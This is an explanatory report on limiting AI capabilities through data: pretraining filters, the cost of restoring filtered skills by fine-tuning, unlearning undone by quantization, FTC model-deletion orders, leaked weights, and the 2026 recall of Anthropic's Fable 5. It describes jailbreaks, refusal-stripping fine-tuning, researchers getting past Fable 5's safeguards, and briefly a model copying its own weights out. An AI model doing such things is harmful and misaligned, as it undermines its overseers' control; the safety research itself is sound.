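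Some tasks have no reliable check on the result, such as advising a grieving person, reaching a fair legal settlement or writing a good novel. A model then has to judge its own work, and its judgment may be wrong in the same way as its answer. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that models asked to criticize and revise their own text usually stop improving within a few rounds. Some fail to correct a mistake even after someone points it out, and bad feedback can strengthen a false belief. People can still supply useful judgments on these tasks, although developers need far fewer of them than the trillions of tokens used in pretraining.

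Fresh facts are harder to replace. A system can't learn who won yesterday's election, or what a particular customer now wants, by practicing on old text. Some new facts come from instruments, such as a weather station or a car's cameras, rather than from people. But facts about people's choices have to come from people, which is why recommender systems depend so much on recent clicks. A language model can often look up a new fact instead of learning it in training, so a publisher that wants to withhold a fact has to keep it from search tools as well as training crawlers.

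Owners of specialized knowledge have the most power over a developer when that knowledge is private. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialized datasets improved models as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would have. They give classified weapons research and records of undisclosed software flaws as examples of data that could add dangerous abilities. A government or laboratory that keeps such data secret may slow a developer considerably, unless the developer can produce the data through its own experiments.

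## Whether withholding data before training keeps a capability out

If a laboratory keeps its records secret, they stay out of everyone's models. Developers can also keep public material out of their own models by removing it from the training data. Some researchers think this filtering is the most promising way to control AI through data. They argue that a model can't give users dangerous information it never learned.

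Most other safeguards leave the dangerous knowledge in the weights. A developer can train a chatbot to refuse certain questions, but users keep finding wordings, called jailbreaks, that get around the refusals. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the refusals by fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, argues that suppressing knowledge after training could work only when people use a model through software that its developer monitors. Nobody monitors an open-weight model on a private computer. But if a model lacks the knowledge, so does every copy, and nobody has to track the copies down.

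Filtering training data is relevant only to the claim about slowing. Its value depends on whether it keeps the model from learning a skill, and on how hard it is to teach the model that skill afterward.

### How a filter works

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, the paper behind EleutherAI's post, built a filter for biology that might help someone make a weapon. They started with a list of keywords, which a language model extracted from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. A simple program searched the training data for these words. It approved about 92 percent of the documents at once and flagged those that contained two or more of the keywords. A classifier, a small language model trained on 198,184 labeled documents, could then give the flagged documents a closer look. It estimated the probability p(d) that document d belonged to the dangerous subject, and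 the filter removed the document if

p(d) > c

where c is a threshold that the researchers chose. A lower threshold catches more dangerous documents but also removes more harmless ones. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent as much computation as training the model.

O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. For the first 500 billion tokens of training text, they skipped the classifier and removed everything the keyword search flagged. They compared this strict filter with the two-step one, which adds the classifier, only on the last 50 billion tokens.

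A good classifier does not guarantee a good filter. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared several classifiers for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They graded each one with a standard measure:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and R is the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 1. The best classifier, a large model following written instructions, scored 0.96. A much smaller model fine-tuned for the task scored 0.94, and it scanned the training data because the large one was too expensive.

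When Chen and colleagues added the large classifier as a second step, the resulting model did slightly better on questions about weapons than a model trained with no filter. They had tested the classifiers on documents written by a language model, and they suspect that real documents are too different from these. A developer may therefore have to train a model on the filtered data to find out whether the filter works.

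Removing whole documents is also a crude method, because a harmless document can contain a few dangerous sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English documents. They therefore filtered single tokens. Their method changes the training loss to

L(w) = −Σ m_t log p_w(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

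where m_t is 0 for a filtered token and 1 for every other token. The model can still read a filtered token as part of the context, but it gets no practice in predicting it. In a stricter version, they also replaced the token with a placeholder so that the model could not read it.

Rathi and Radford tried to remove models' knowledge of medicine while keeping their knowledge of biology, as a harmless stand-in for separating dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge. They trained models with 521 million weights at many filtering thresholds. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did.

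### What filtered models fail to learn

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights, some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, and tested them with four-option multiple-choice questions on weapons-related biology. A model could score 46 percent on the original test by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others. On the harder version, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge.

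Anthropic's result sounds similar but is much weaker. Chen and colleagues report that filtering reduced harmful knowledge by 33 percent. On four-option questions about weapons, accuracy fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, and guessing would give 25. The share of above-chance performance that survived was

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

so the filter removed a third of it. The actual difference was 2.9 percentage points. The unfiltered model knew so little about the subject that the test could hardly have shown a large effect, and the result gives little idea of what filtering would do to a model that knows the subject well.

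Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They measured the effect of filtering by estimating how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as poorly as a filtered one. To match the largest filtered model, it would need about one-thirtieth of the computation that model used with document filtering, and one seven-thousandth with token filtering. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and one of their answers to health questions began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

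Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, which is encouraging for developers because leading models are far larger than the ones tested. But all these figures measure what a model knows when training ends, before anyone has tried to teach it more.

Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behavior. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which models trained on data filtered to remove toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models that had seen it. They suspect that a model needs precise facts from a few documents to answer a technical question, but can produce an insult without any special knowledge.

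A filtered model may also need to recognize a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse medical questions. The model trained with the stricter kind of token filtering refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The model trained with document filtering had trouble telling the two apart, and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

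Chen and colleagues also suggest filtering out of the training data papers that describe how a model might deceive or sabotage its developers. They hope this would make models both less able and less inclined to do such things. If O'Brien and colleagues are right about the difference between knowledge and behavior, filtering is more likely to reduce the ability than the inclination.

### How other data fills the gap

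A filter removes the examples of a skill, but a model may learn part of the skill from the remaining data. Marosi and Antal (2026) measured how much in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. Most of their work uses chess, where a program can check whether a move is legal. In about 7 percent of positions, the player's king is under attack, or in check, and the player must respond to the attack.

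They trained small language models on records of chess games, treating each move as a token. In most experiments, the models could read the replies to check but were not trained to predict some or all of them, as in Rathi and Radford's first method. In a stricter experiment, they used only games without any checks.

The models trained without any checks still learned a lot about answering them. Marosi and Antal looked at the first check in each of a set of new games and ranked the legal replies by the probability the model gave them. The move the player had actually made came first in 65 to 68 percent of games, compared with 68 to 71 percent for models trained normally.

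This comparison leaves out illegal moves, where filtering did the most damage. A model that received replies to check as input but was not trained to produce them gave 48 percent of its probability to moves that ignored the attack on the king, compared with 2 percent for a normally trained model. The filtered model was good at judging which replies were strong, but it often failed to apply the rule that a check must be answered.

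Marosi and Antal derived a formula for the gap that filtering leaves. Let q be the probability that the model chooses a legal escape and not a move that leaves the king under attack. The odds of an escape are q / (1 − q). If the model keeps a share f of the examples, its odds are a mixture of two extremes:

odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

Here odds(1) belongs to a model that practiced on every example and odds(0) to a model that practiced on none. All three models must be equally good at predicting the rest of the data. The support that a skill gets from other data is τ, defined by

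odds(0) / odds(1) = τ / (1 + τ)

Dividing the first equation by odds(1) and substituting the second gives

odds(f) / odds(1) = f + (1 − f) τ / (1 + τ) = (f + τ) / (1 + τ)

Filtering therefore changes the log-odds by ln((f + τ) / (1 + τ)), which is negative whenever the filter removes anything.

Suppose a model with all the examples would escape check 80 percent of the time, which means odds of 4. A filter removes 90 percent of the examples, so f = 0.1. If τ = 0.15, the odds become 4 × 0.25 / 1.15 ≈ 0.87, and the model escapes 47 percent of the time. If τ = 0.015, they become 4 × 0.115 / 1.015 ≈ 0.45, and it escapes only 31 percent of the time. Other filters give these results:

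| Share of examples kept | Success when τ = 0.15 | Success when τ = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 80% |
| 30% | 61% | 55% |
| 10% | 47% | 31% |
| None | 34% | 6% |

The two values of τ are close to those that Marosi and Antal measured at an early and a late stage of training. Support from other data shrank because a model trained directly on the skill improves faster than one that learns it indirectly, so the same filter leaves a wider gap in a more advanced model. This agrees with Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering has more effect on larger models, since those models had also made more progress.

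The table also shows why small leaks matter. With τ = 0.015, a filter that lets through a tenth of the examples leaves the model with a success rate of 31 percent instead of 6. At that point, most of the model's skill comes from the examples the filter missed.

The formula describes a single chess position. Across a whole test, scores moved only 55 to 67 percent as far on the logarithmic scale as the formula predicts, because positions vary in difficulty. If scores move 0.6 times as far, a score of 80 percent would fall to about 62 percent in the early case and 52 percent in the late one.

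The formula also fits some skills better than others. It predicted the results accurately for chess, and fairly well for a 7-billion-weight language model naming the capitals of countries. Marosi and Antal had to adjust it to fit the results for the board game Othello, written descriptions of molecules, nested brackets and English grammar. The delay barely changed as chess models grew from 9.7 million to 3 billion weights, so a developer could use small models to estimate a filter's effect on a large one.

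A broader filter can reduce how much the remaining data makes up for what was withheld. When Marosi and Antal also withheld practice on related positions, where a careless move would expose a king that was not yet in check, τ fell by 63 percent. Withholding random groups of positions reduced it by 19 or 33 percent, depending on the size of the group. Similarly, if a filter removes only the most dangerous biology documents, ordinary biology may supply part of what is missing, but removing that too makes the model less useful to doctors and scientists.

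### The cost of regaining a skill

Someone who has the weights and the missing data can teach the model what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning their models for up to 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens of text on the filtered subject. The filtered models resisted better than the alternatives in almost every attack. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

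Circuit breaking, one of the alternatives to filtering, scrambles a model's internal processing of a dangerous subject after the model has learned it. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, but it did not produce the dangerous knowledge in models trained on filtered data, because they had never learned it.

Marosi and Antal point out that 300 million tokens is only 0.055 percent of the tokens used in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands, but they think good data would be harder to get. The collection that supplied their test questions and fine-tuning documents reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make, and actually dangerous material might require rarer expertise.

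Marosi and Antal measured how much data a model needs to regain a skill once the missing examples are restored, and compared this with what a new model of the same size needs to reach the same level from scratch. The most advanced chess models needed less than 1 percent as much, or 3.1 to 7.5 percent if the count includes some preparatory training steps, which contained none of the missing examples.

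A trained model might learn any rule faster than a new one. To rule this out, the researchers made up a false rule for replying to check as a control. It swapped the names of the moves according to a fixed scheme, so that the "correct" reply had nothing to do with escaping the attack. A new model needed almost exactly as much data to learn the false rule as the real one. But the filtered models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the false rule as for the real one, so they had already learned something specific to the real skill.

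They repeated the test with larger models, including one that had learned to program from text with very little code in the language Rust:

| Withheld skill | Data needed to regain it, compared with learning from scratch | Data needed for the false version, compared with the real one |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to check, most advanced chess models | 0.1–0.8% | 2.4–16 times, across several stages of training |
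| Capitals, 7 billion weights, latest stage | 1.1–1.8% | 12 times |
| Rust, 7 billion weights | 2.1% to close half the gap, 13% to close nine-tenths | Not tested |

The target for capitals was a 20 percent probability on the right answer, which was low given that the models trained on capitals throughout ended at 33 and 39 percent. Models from the three earliest stages of training still did not reach it after capitals returned to the training data.

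In the Rust experiment, the filter cut the language to 3 percent of its normal share of the training data. The filtered model then predicted Rust terms with 52 percent accuracy, compared with 76 percent for an unfiltered model. Its short programs compiled 18 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the unfiltered model. After both models trained on another 500 million tokens of unfiltered text, the compile rates were 37 percent for the filtered model and 41 percent for the unfiltered one.

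The 2.1 percent figure makes Rust look easier to regain than it was, because the filtered model had already trained on 259,000 Rust tokens that got past the filter. With those included, it needed 28 percent as much Rust as the unfiltered model to reach the same accuracy. Both models had trained on only about 4 billion tokens before the missing text was added back, far fewer than O'Brien's 550 billion.

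As the filtered model gets better at everything else, it falls further behind at the withheld skill, because the same progress would help a model that had also practiced the skill even more. Yet the filtered model also needs less training to regain the skill, because its progress elsewhere gives it most of what the skill requires. For example, a chess model that can keep track of every piece has little left to learn about escaping from check.

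Marosi and Antal express the saving as a function of s, the surplus. This is how far a model that had practiced the skill, at the same stage of general progress, would exceed the target level, measured in log odds. Once s is above zero, a single line through their results for chess, grammar and molecules gives

cost ≈ 10^(−0.53 − 0.97s)

where cost is a share of the data needed from scratch. It is about 30 percent at s = 0, 3 percent at s = 1 and 0.3 percent at s = 2. The fall was steeper for chess and grammar than for molecules, where each unit of surplus cut the cost about fourfold instead of tenfold.

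Very little has to change inside the model. In one experiment, researchers recorded how a small chess model's weights changed as it regained the skill. Adding the same change to later versions of that model, without training them, raised the probability of a legal reply to check from about 35 percent to about 61 percent.

Among models that had scored close to the minimum on a withheld skill, the score correctly predicted which of two models would regain it more easily only 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. The surplus did so 85 percent of the time. So a developer that tests a filtered model and finds no sign of a dangerous skill still doesn't know how easily somebody could add it.

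Withholding the data for a skill still works better than trying to remove the skill later. Chess models that had never trained on replies to check needed 5 to 20 times as much data to learn them as models that had learned the skill and then lost it, whether through unlearning or lack of practice. This advantage shrinks if the filter misses some examples. Models trained on 3 percent of the examples needed only a quarter as much further training as models trained on none.

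### Cheap recovery in biology and medicine

Models built for biology give a more direct test, because several developers already leave viruses out of the training data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict missing parts of a protein, much as a language model predicts words. They compared models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, trained with and without viral proteins.

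The filter mainly affected predictions about viral proteins. Between the smallest and largest sizes, unfiltered models became much better at predicting how mutations affect these proteins, while models trained without them improved only about 36 percent as much. On other proteins, both groups improved by about the same amount.

Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, and the computing cost was less than $80 even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of O'Brien's fine-tuning runs would cost about $50 if the attacker already had the data. For proteins, this assumption is realistic because most of the relevant data is public.

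Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models were harder to restore and needed a larger share of their original training data, whereas Rathi and Radford had found that this share falls as models grow. Different training plans may explain part of the disagreement. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more, so the same amount of fine-tuning was a smaller share of the total.

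The results also depend on the level of skill the model has to reach. Marosi and Antal measured how hard it was to reach a fixed level, which gets easier as a model improves. Maiwald and colleagues required each filtered model to catch up with an unfiltered model of the same size, which gets harder with size because the unfiltered model is also better. The chess experiments more closely match the situation of someone who needs only a certain level of skill, not the best possible.

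One result from the protein models supports controlling data. When the researchers removed only some virus families from the training data, the models did worse mainly on those families and learned little about them from the others. If nobody had published the data on a dangerous family, an attacker might find that data hard to replace.

Developers may be able to make recovery harder by using the removed documents against the skill. In Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, a model trains on filtered text as usual, but after every 50 steps it takes one step on removed medical documents in the opposite direction:

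w ← w + η∇L_med(w)

L_med is the loss on the medical documents. The plus sign, in place of the usual minus, makes the model's predictions of medical text worse. Glarou and Jaggi then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model:

| Model with about 1 billion weights | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering alone | 0.10 million |
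| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with steps against medicine | 2.09 million |

With the extra steps, recovery took about 20 times as much training, with little loss of general ability, and the advantage grew with the size of the model. But the 2.09 million tokens needed for recovery are still only about 0.01 percent of the model's pretraining data.

These token counts probably understate the work an attacker would have to do. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style, without learning much medicine. O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge more directly and found it came back far more slowly.

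### Knowledge supplied while the model runs

Knowledge filtered out of the training data can still reach a model through its input, without any change to the weights. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, which were hard for anyone but an expert to answer without the summaries. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the right summary, because filtering had removed facts from their weights but left them able to read.

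Circuit breaking helped here, because it interferes with the model's use of dangerous information wherever that information comes from. Combining it with filtering gave better protection than either method alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put the answer in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the filtered material with false information, by having a language model rewrite the dangerous documents with errors and mixing the results into the training data. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the trained model's test score. They suspect the false documents still taught it the subject's vocabulary and helped it guess.

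How much search tools weaken filtering depends on what the user could do without the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can give a model the right document could also read it themselves. This is reassuring if the document contains a complete answer, but less so if the model can find twenty documents, combine them and explain the result to someone who would not have understood any of them.

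A company that runs a hosted model could use this weakness to control who gets sensitive help. It could leave sensitive knowledge out of the weights and keep it in a separate database, which the model would search only for approved users. An approved biologist could then get help that the general public could not. This would not protect an open-weight model, because its users choose which databases to connect.

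### What AI companies have found

Several companies filter their training data but disclose little about how they do it. In documentation for an open-weight model, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI says it removed hazardous biology data by reusing filters from its hosted model GPT-4o. O'Brien and colleagues complain that no leading developer has explained precisely what it removed, how much, or how it measured the effect.

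Anthropic's later experience was less encouraging than its 2025 experiment. Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at the company, wrote on X that Anthropic had considered filtering as a defense against chemical and biological weapons but decided not to rely on it. Removing only text directly about such weapons had "relatively small effects" on what the models could do. Wei did agree that a model without dangerous knowledge would be safe from jailbreaks and from people who steal the weights.

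Broader filters gave mixed results. Wei expected that an effective filter would have to remove so much biology and chemistry that the models would be far less useful to scientists, and that filtering would become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic preferred classifiers that monitor a model's inputs and outputs, since it can update them when somebody finds a new jailbreak.

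A researcher who had worked on filtering for open-weight models welcomed Wei's account but wanted more evidence. Wei had not explained how Anthropic built its filters, which tests it used, or whether it had trained models to check its conclusions. It was also unclear whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless text on nearby subjects. In the researcher's own work, doing so had prevented most of the damage to models' knowledge of ordinary biology. The researcher suggested training a filtered model for the public, then teaching the removed material to a second version for registered scientists.

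Other critics objected that much of Wei's case consisted of predictions. One defender of Wei's position thought better models might infer what a filter had removed, and a critic replied that there was no evidence for this. Marosi and Antal's chess experiments have since provided some evidence for it.

The disagreement matters less for hosted models than for open-weight ones. Anthropic can monitor its own models, so it has an alternative to filtering. A developer that publishes its weights cannot monitor how they are used, so even a modest improvement from filtering may be worth having.

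Moonshot, a Chinese company, tried this with its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the company removed material about cyberattacks from training to limit misuse of the published weights. It also trained a version without these cuts, which makes the effect easy to see. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the results were:

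| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But they removed only about a sixth of the model's improvement over its predecessor, K3, and the released model still succeeded more than twice as often as K3. DeepSeek's open-weight model is slightly better, and a hacker could use that instead.

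Moonshot's results are an imperfect test of withholding data before training, because the new model is built on the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The cuts could not remove what the base model had already learned about cyberattacks. A filter applied from the start of pretraining might have limited that capability more.

Hacking is also especially hard to filter out. Exploiting a flaw in a program requires understanding what the code does and where it goes wrong, and so does fixing the flaw. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents, less than a point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot could remove lessons about attacks, but removing the programming knowledge behind them would spoil the model as a coding product.

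## Whether a trained model can be taken back

Moonshot could keep cyberattacks out of the later stages of training, but its base model had already learned something about them. To undo what a model has learned, somebody has to change the weights, destroy them, or stop people from running them. A company that holds the only copy can do any of these, but all three become much harder once other people have copies.

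### Deleting the data and deleting the model

Erasing a dataset leaves the weights as they were, and it is also hard to subtract the data's influence from them afterward. Let w₀ stand for the weights at the start, and g_t for the slope of the loss on the t-th batch of data. After T steps the weights are

w_T = w₀ − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)

The saved file contains w_T but not the separate terms, so deleting a batch of photographs after training does not remove its term from the sum. Even a developer who had recorded every term could not undo the effect of the unwanted ones by adding them back, because each step began from weights that the earlier steps had changed. Without the photographs, all the later terms would have been different.

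A company can therefore give up its data and still keep most of the data's value. Vincent and colleagues concluded that data strikers would need a law covering models as well as ratings. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has since imposed similar requirements on individual companies.

The Federal Trade Commission has not always required companies to give up technology developed with improperly obtained data. According to *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2021), an earlier settlement let Google and YouTube keep algorithms they had improved with illegally obtained data about children. Another did not require Facebook to give up any of its facial recognition technology.

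The FTC changed course in January 2021 with Everalbum, a California company whose app, Ever, stored people's photos. According to the FTC, Everalbum took millions of faces from users' photos and combined them with public datasets to make four datasets for developing facial recognition. The technology developed from one of these datasets sorted photos in the app and was also used in services Everalbum sold to other businesses. The FTC alleged that the company misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. Everalbum settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

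The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required Everalbum to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from Ever's users, because deleting only the photos would have left the company with the product it had built from them. Everalbum had 30 days to delete the photos and videos of people who had asked to close their accounts, and 90 days to delete the models. It also had to confirm each deletion in a sworn statement.

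Two later cases extended the method. In one, WW, formerly Weight Watchers, settled charges in March 2022 that its Kurbo app had improperly collected health information from children as young as eight. Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* identifies this as the first use of model deletion under the US children's online privacy law. Like the Everalbum order, the WW order covered any model built even partly from the data and set a 90-day deadline.

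The other case involved Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial recognition system had wrongly tagged customers as shoplifters. Bloomberg Law's *Rite Aid Banned From AI Facial Recognition by FTC After Misuse* (2023) reports that the settlement barred the company from using the technology for five years. According to the FTC, Rite Aid also had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and tell third parties to do the same. That instruction matters because a supplier can still have a copy of a model after the company deletes its own. The deletion terms in the Everalbum order include no such instruction.

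These orders are the clearest legal recognition that deleting data is not enough, but they depend heavily on honesty. The FTC can demand Everalbum's records and interview its staff, but a model is a file, and an employee who kept a copy on a private drive would be hard to catch. The Everalbum order also lets the company keep material it must preserve for other legal reasons, such as a lawsuit. And a 90-day deadline suits a privacy violation much better than an emergency.

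The phrase "in whole or in part" would be far harsher on a large language model than on a photo app. If a court applied it to a model trained on 22 trillion tokens, one unlawful source among thousands would be enough to require deleting the whole model. Developers would then have a strong reason to check their data before training, but also to look for a cheaper alternative to retraining.

### Retraining and unlearning

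The surest way to remove the influence of some data is to destroy the weights and train a new model without it. The cost is easy to estimate. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token:

C ≈ 6ND

N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. For a model with 7 billion weights trained on 22 trillion tokens, like the one in *K2-Horizon*, C is about 9 × 10²³ operations. A chip that sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would take 73 years to train this model, and a thousand chips would take about 27 days. This model is small enough to run on a laptop, and a developer of a leading model would have to repeat months of work on far more chips, perhaps for each new deletion order.

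Researchers have tried to get the same result with less computation. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and combines their answers. To remove the influence of one example, a developer retrains only the model trained on it. With 20 parts, this repeats about 5 percent of the training.

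The saving disappears quickly as the number of examples grows. If a developer must remove m examples scattered at random among k parts, the expected share of the models that need retraining is

1 − (1 − 1/k)^m

If the training data is split into 20 parts and a separate model is trained on each, removing 20 randomly scattered examples means retraining an average of 64 percent of the models, and removing 100 means retraining more than 99 percent. Everalbum, which had used millions of faces, would have saved nothing this way. The method also works poorly for large language models, because each model learns from only its own part of the data.

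Approximate unlearning takes the existing weights and adjusts them. One common approach is to continue training so as to lower

L_keep(w) − λL_forget(w)

L_keep is the loss on ordinary text and L_forget is the loss on the unwanted material, so the model gets worse at predicting the unwanted material while staying good at predicting ordinary text. λ sets the balance between the two. If it is too high, the model loses useful abilities along with the unwanted ones, and if it is too low, the unwanted knowledge remains. This method takes a tiny fraction of the computation of retraining, but it does not guarantee that the new weights resemble those of a model that never saw the material.

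A model can stop giving an answer without losing the information. Deeb and Roger (2024) tested for this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*. They had models unlearn a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and asked about the others. The others couldn't be inferred from the retrained facts, so any correct answers beyond guesswork had to come from information still in the weights. On these other facts, the models recovered 88 percent of the accuracy they had before unlearning.

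The material can even come back by accident. People who run models on their own computers often round the weights to save memory, a process called quantization. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that models still had, on average, 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost after unlearning designed to preserve their other abilities. Rounding the weights to four bits each raised this to 83 percent.

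This probably happens because gentle unlearning changes each weight only slightly. Suppose it changes a weight from 0.42 to 0.39, and the rounded file stores weights only in steps of 0.1. Both values round to 0.4, which erases the change. A more aggressive method's changes would survive the rounding but would do more damage to the model's other abilities.

These experiments used models that are now several generations old, and later work is more hopeful. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a partly scrambled copy of an unlearned model to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. Those outputs no longer showed the unwanted skill, so the copy had little chance to pick it up. In tests on language and arithmetic, the copy resisted relearning about as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80 percent as much computation.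 This is a real reduction, but a developer may still have to come close to full retraining before the removal lasts. Withholding the data from the start still works better, as Marosi and Antal's chess experiments showed.

Approximate unlearning is most useful to a company that keeps its model's weights private, because customers cannot round the weights and can fine-tune them only if the company offers that service. The company can also repeat the procedure when somebody finds a way around it. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but people can keep using the old one.

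### Copies

Weights usually take up two bytes each, so a model with 7 billion of them fills

7,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 14 gigabytes

which is less than many video games. Rounding the weights to four bits cuts this to 3.5 gigabytes. Larger models take longer to copy, but not long enough to give an authority much time:

| Number of weights | File size | Download at 100 megabits per second | Download at 1 gigabit per second |
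|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 gigabytes | 19 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 70 billion | 140 gigabytes | 3 hours | 19 minutes |
| 750 billion | 1,500 gigabytes | 33 hours | 3 hours |

A developer has little control over a model once its weights leak. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a group of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights, and offered the files only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later somebody posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and people began sharing them over BitTorrent. Meta asked websites to remove copies, which could make the files harder to find but had no effect on those people had already downloaded. In July Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

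A little arithmetic shows why a recall of open weights would fail even if nearly everyone cooperated. If n people hold copies and each deletes theirs with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that no copy survives is

pⁿ

If a thousand people hold copies of a model and each is independently 99 percent likely to comply with a request to delete it, the chance that all of them comply is about 1 in 23,000. One surviving copy is enough to replace all the others. Fine-tuning a model also changes its file, so a search for exact matches would miss fine-tuned versions.

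A hosted model avoids this problem as long as its provider controls every copy, because the provider can stop answering requests. The provider would lose that control if someone stole the weights or if the model copied its own weights to outside computers, because the model could then run without the provider.

Even if no one has copied the model, a provider that withdraws it cannot take back what it has already produced. The customer keeps any computer code, list of software flaws or set of instructions after the service ends.

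### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The largest test of whether a provider can withdraw a hosted model came in June 2026. Since April, Anthropic had been sharing Claude Mythos Preview with selected organizations through Project Glasswing, so that they could find flaws in their own software before attackers did. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. On June 9 the company released two successors, Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and Claude Fable 5 to the public. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards against misuse.

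Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way past some of those safeguards. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the discovery on a June 11 call with White House officials that was meant to be about something else. The officials urged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, who was already worried that such models could help people attack the financial system.

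Government officials first spent hours early on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but the company refused, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At 1 p.m. in Washington, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. They were still running when a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Under its terms, Anthropic needed permission before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States, and could face criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. By about 10 p.m., Fable 5's users had lost access.

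Anthropic turned both models off for everyone, although the letter did not order it to. Americans could lawfully have kept using them, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes Fable 5 as "a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

Anthropic had managed a much narrower cutoff a few weeks earlier. A source close to the company told Herrera and Nolan that, at the government's request, it had quickly removed one telecommunications company's access to Mythos. This was easy because Anthropic had a short list of known partners. A provider that doesn't know who its customers are may have to cut off everyone or no one, because it can't single out the dangerous ones.

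Anthropic also had to involve other companies, because customers could use its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces a notice in which Amazon tells customers that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions". Several companies may therefore control access to a hosted model, and a recall works only if access is shut off through all of them.

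It is less certain whether some testers kept the April model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in its statement and promised that access to "all other Anthropic models" would continue. Read literally, that includes Mythos Preview, though Anthropic did not mention it by name. But *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the order as covering the company's "Mythos and Fable models", which could include Mythos Preview. If testers did keep it, the recall left a closely related model running at some of the organizations that had lost Mythos 5.

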